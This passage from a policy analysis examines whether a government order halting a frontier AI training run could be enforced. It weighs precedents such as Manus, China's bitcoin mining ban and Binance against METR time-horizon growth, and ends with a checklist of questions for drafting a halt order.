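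Allies would be easier to work with, but they could still disagree about whether a project is dangerous. Chambers recalls that in 2001 the US Justice Department was prepared to allow a merger between General Electric and Honeywell if the companies sold a few businesses, but the European Commission prohibited it. The merger collapsed worldwide because the companies' contract required European approval. An AI developer that had promised its lenders or chip suppliers to obey certain governments' orders would be similarly vulnerable to an order from any one of those governments.

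### Whether strict rules would push AI developers abroad

Gordon gives a reason to expect flight over the longer term. Chinese founders who stay at home lose access to American money and chips, but those who move later attract Beijing's attention when they try to sell the company or list its shares. Founders may therefore start their companies abroad. A government would find these companies harder to deal with than ones that leave suddenly, because a company that never had an office, staff or shareholders at home has nothing there to seize.

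The prediction is about ownership and investment rules, though, and much of the pressure on those founders comes from American restrictions. It doesn't show that founders would give up the best chips to avoid a 90-day halt. Manus may well have moved partly to get closer to those chips. Chambers also lists what founders gain by starting in China, including data, cheaper engineers, good infrastructure and cheap electricity.

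There is more concrete evidence that moving doesn't work well, at least in the short term. Most of the largest sites are in the United States, export controls limit what a Chinese host can offer, and new sites of comparable size take years to finish. Gordon notes that TikTok and the fashion company Shein also set up in Singapore to escape political trouble, but neither got what it wanted. Chambers concludes that changing a company's registration doesn't necessarily free it from the state where its work began.

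The hardware argument is stronger for a large run already under way. Gordon's argument becomes stronger over several years, because investors can put the next data centre in another country and researchers can choose where to start their careers. A halt order is a narrow ban, the kind of rule that has driven the most flight in other industries. But a rare, short order aimed at one project would probably give other developers less reason to leave than repeated orders on unpredictable grounds.

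### A six-month run against the recorded delays

Suppose a developer starts a six-month training run on January 1 and its government orders it to stop on March 1. The developer ignores the order, sends the partly trained model to a foreign affiliate with enough chips and continues training there without losing a day. The run finishes on July 1, four months after the order.

The precedents can be compared with METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

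| Precedent | Delay | The run by then | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's shutdown of bitcoin mines | 37 days | Just over half finished | 1.3 times |
| Manus, from the order to independence | 127 days | Finished five days earlier | 2.2 times |
| Median, from a state's first formal step | About 7 months | Finished three months earlier | 3.8 times |
| Median for home states, from the start of the conduct | About 4 years | Finished years earlier | About 13 doublings |
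| Median for the US as a market state, from the start of the conduct | About 6½ years | Finished years earlier | About 22 doublings |

Only the mining shutdown would have come in time, and it dealt with machines still inside China. Secret indictments also make the seven-month median too short.

The shorter delays are more informative than the last two rows, which aren't forecasts because a trend this fast may not last for years. The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. At the same pace, that would reach about 104 hours in seven months. By the time the state reached the developer, the halted model might be well behind what other companies were selling, and stopping one project does little about a danger that several others will soon present.

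METR's measure is also narrow, mainly covering software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faster growth in the time horizon therefore doesn't mean that every dangerous ability is growing at the same rate.

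The outcome changes if the developer can't find chips right away. Bitcoin's worldwide computing power took about six months to recover after the Chinese shutdown. If the AI developer also lost six months, it would resume on September 1 and finish the following January. A state that took seven months to reach the developer would do so in October, three months before the end of the run. Cutting off chips and power could therefore work even if it only delayed the project, by giving slower legal action time to succeed.

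### Why a later penalty can't halt a run

Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day, the developer that carried on for four months would owe about $1.2 billion. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping the penalty, it would expect to pay about $600 million. That might be acceptable for a model worth tens of billions. Binance paid $4.3 billion and remained the world's largest crypto exchange.

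Prison is a stronger threat than a fine, particularly to employees who don't share in the profits. But either penalty prevents a training run only if it deters the developer beforehand. Once the model exists, neither would undo the training or delete copies held by other people. He Jiankui's prison sentence for editing embryos likewise came too late to prevent the births.

A government can still have good reasons to pursue the case. The penalty may discourage the next developer, and prosecutors may obtain the files, the names of the people who hold copies, or the developer's help in finding them.

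### Questions for a draft order

An official reviewing a draft halt order could use the precedents to ask:

1. Does the order follow the work or the company's address? Sweden taxed local brokers, so investors changed brokers. China's decision on the Manus "project" worked against a company registered in Singapore.
2. Could a lawyer remove an affiliate from the order by rewriting a contract, as American banks did with swap guarantees?
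3. Can officials give orders to the data centre, the chip owner and the power company? Britain closed most of the radio ships through their suppliers and advertisers, and a developer that has left may still depend on suppliers at home.
4. Does the order cover a run that a developer splits between several small sites or subsidiaries? Dan Berkovitz warned that a bank could avoid the 2020 swap thresholds by setting up another subsidiary.
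5. Who has copies of the model on the day of the order, and how will anyone check? The FDA objected to the export of Zhang's embryo more than a year after the baby was born.
6. Which other governments have agreed to act, and how quickly? Dutch firms could supply the radio ships for seven years after Britain's ban.
7. What would a likely host gain by refusing? A large country that wanted the model for itself would have more at stake than Antigua did, and more power to resist.
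8. What does the developer get for obeying? Britain's bookmakers could return to a lawful market. A developer needs to know what evidence would end the halt, and when officials will consider it.
9. Can employees resign and continue the same work abroad? Germany's threat to prosecute stem-cell scientists for foreign work did little to stop those who emigrated for good.
10. Who will check that the work stays stopped? Binance was still under investigation three years after its guilty plea, and bitcoin miners returned to China in secret.
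11. Is the aim to end the run in one country or everywhere? China's ban on bitcoin mining did far more at home than it did worldwide.
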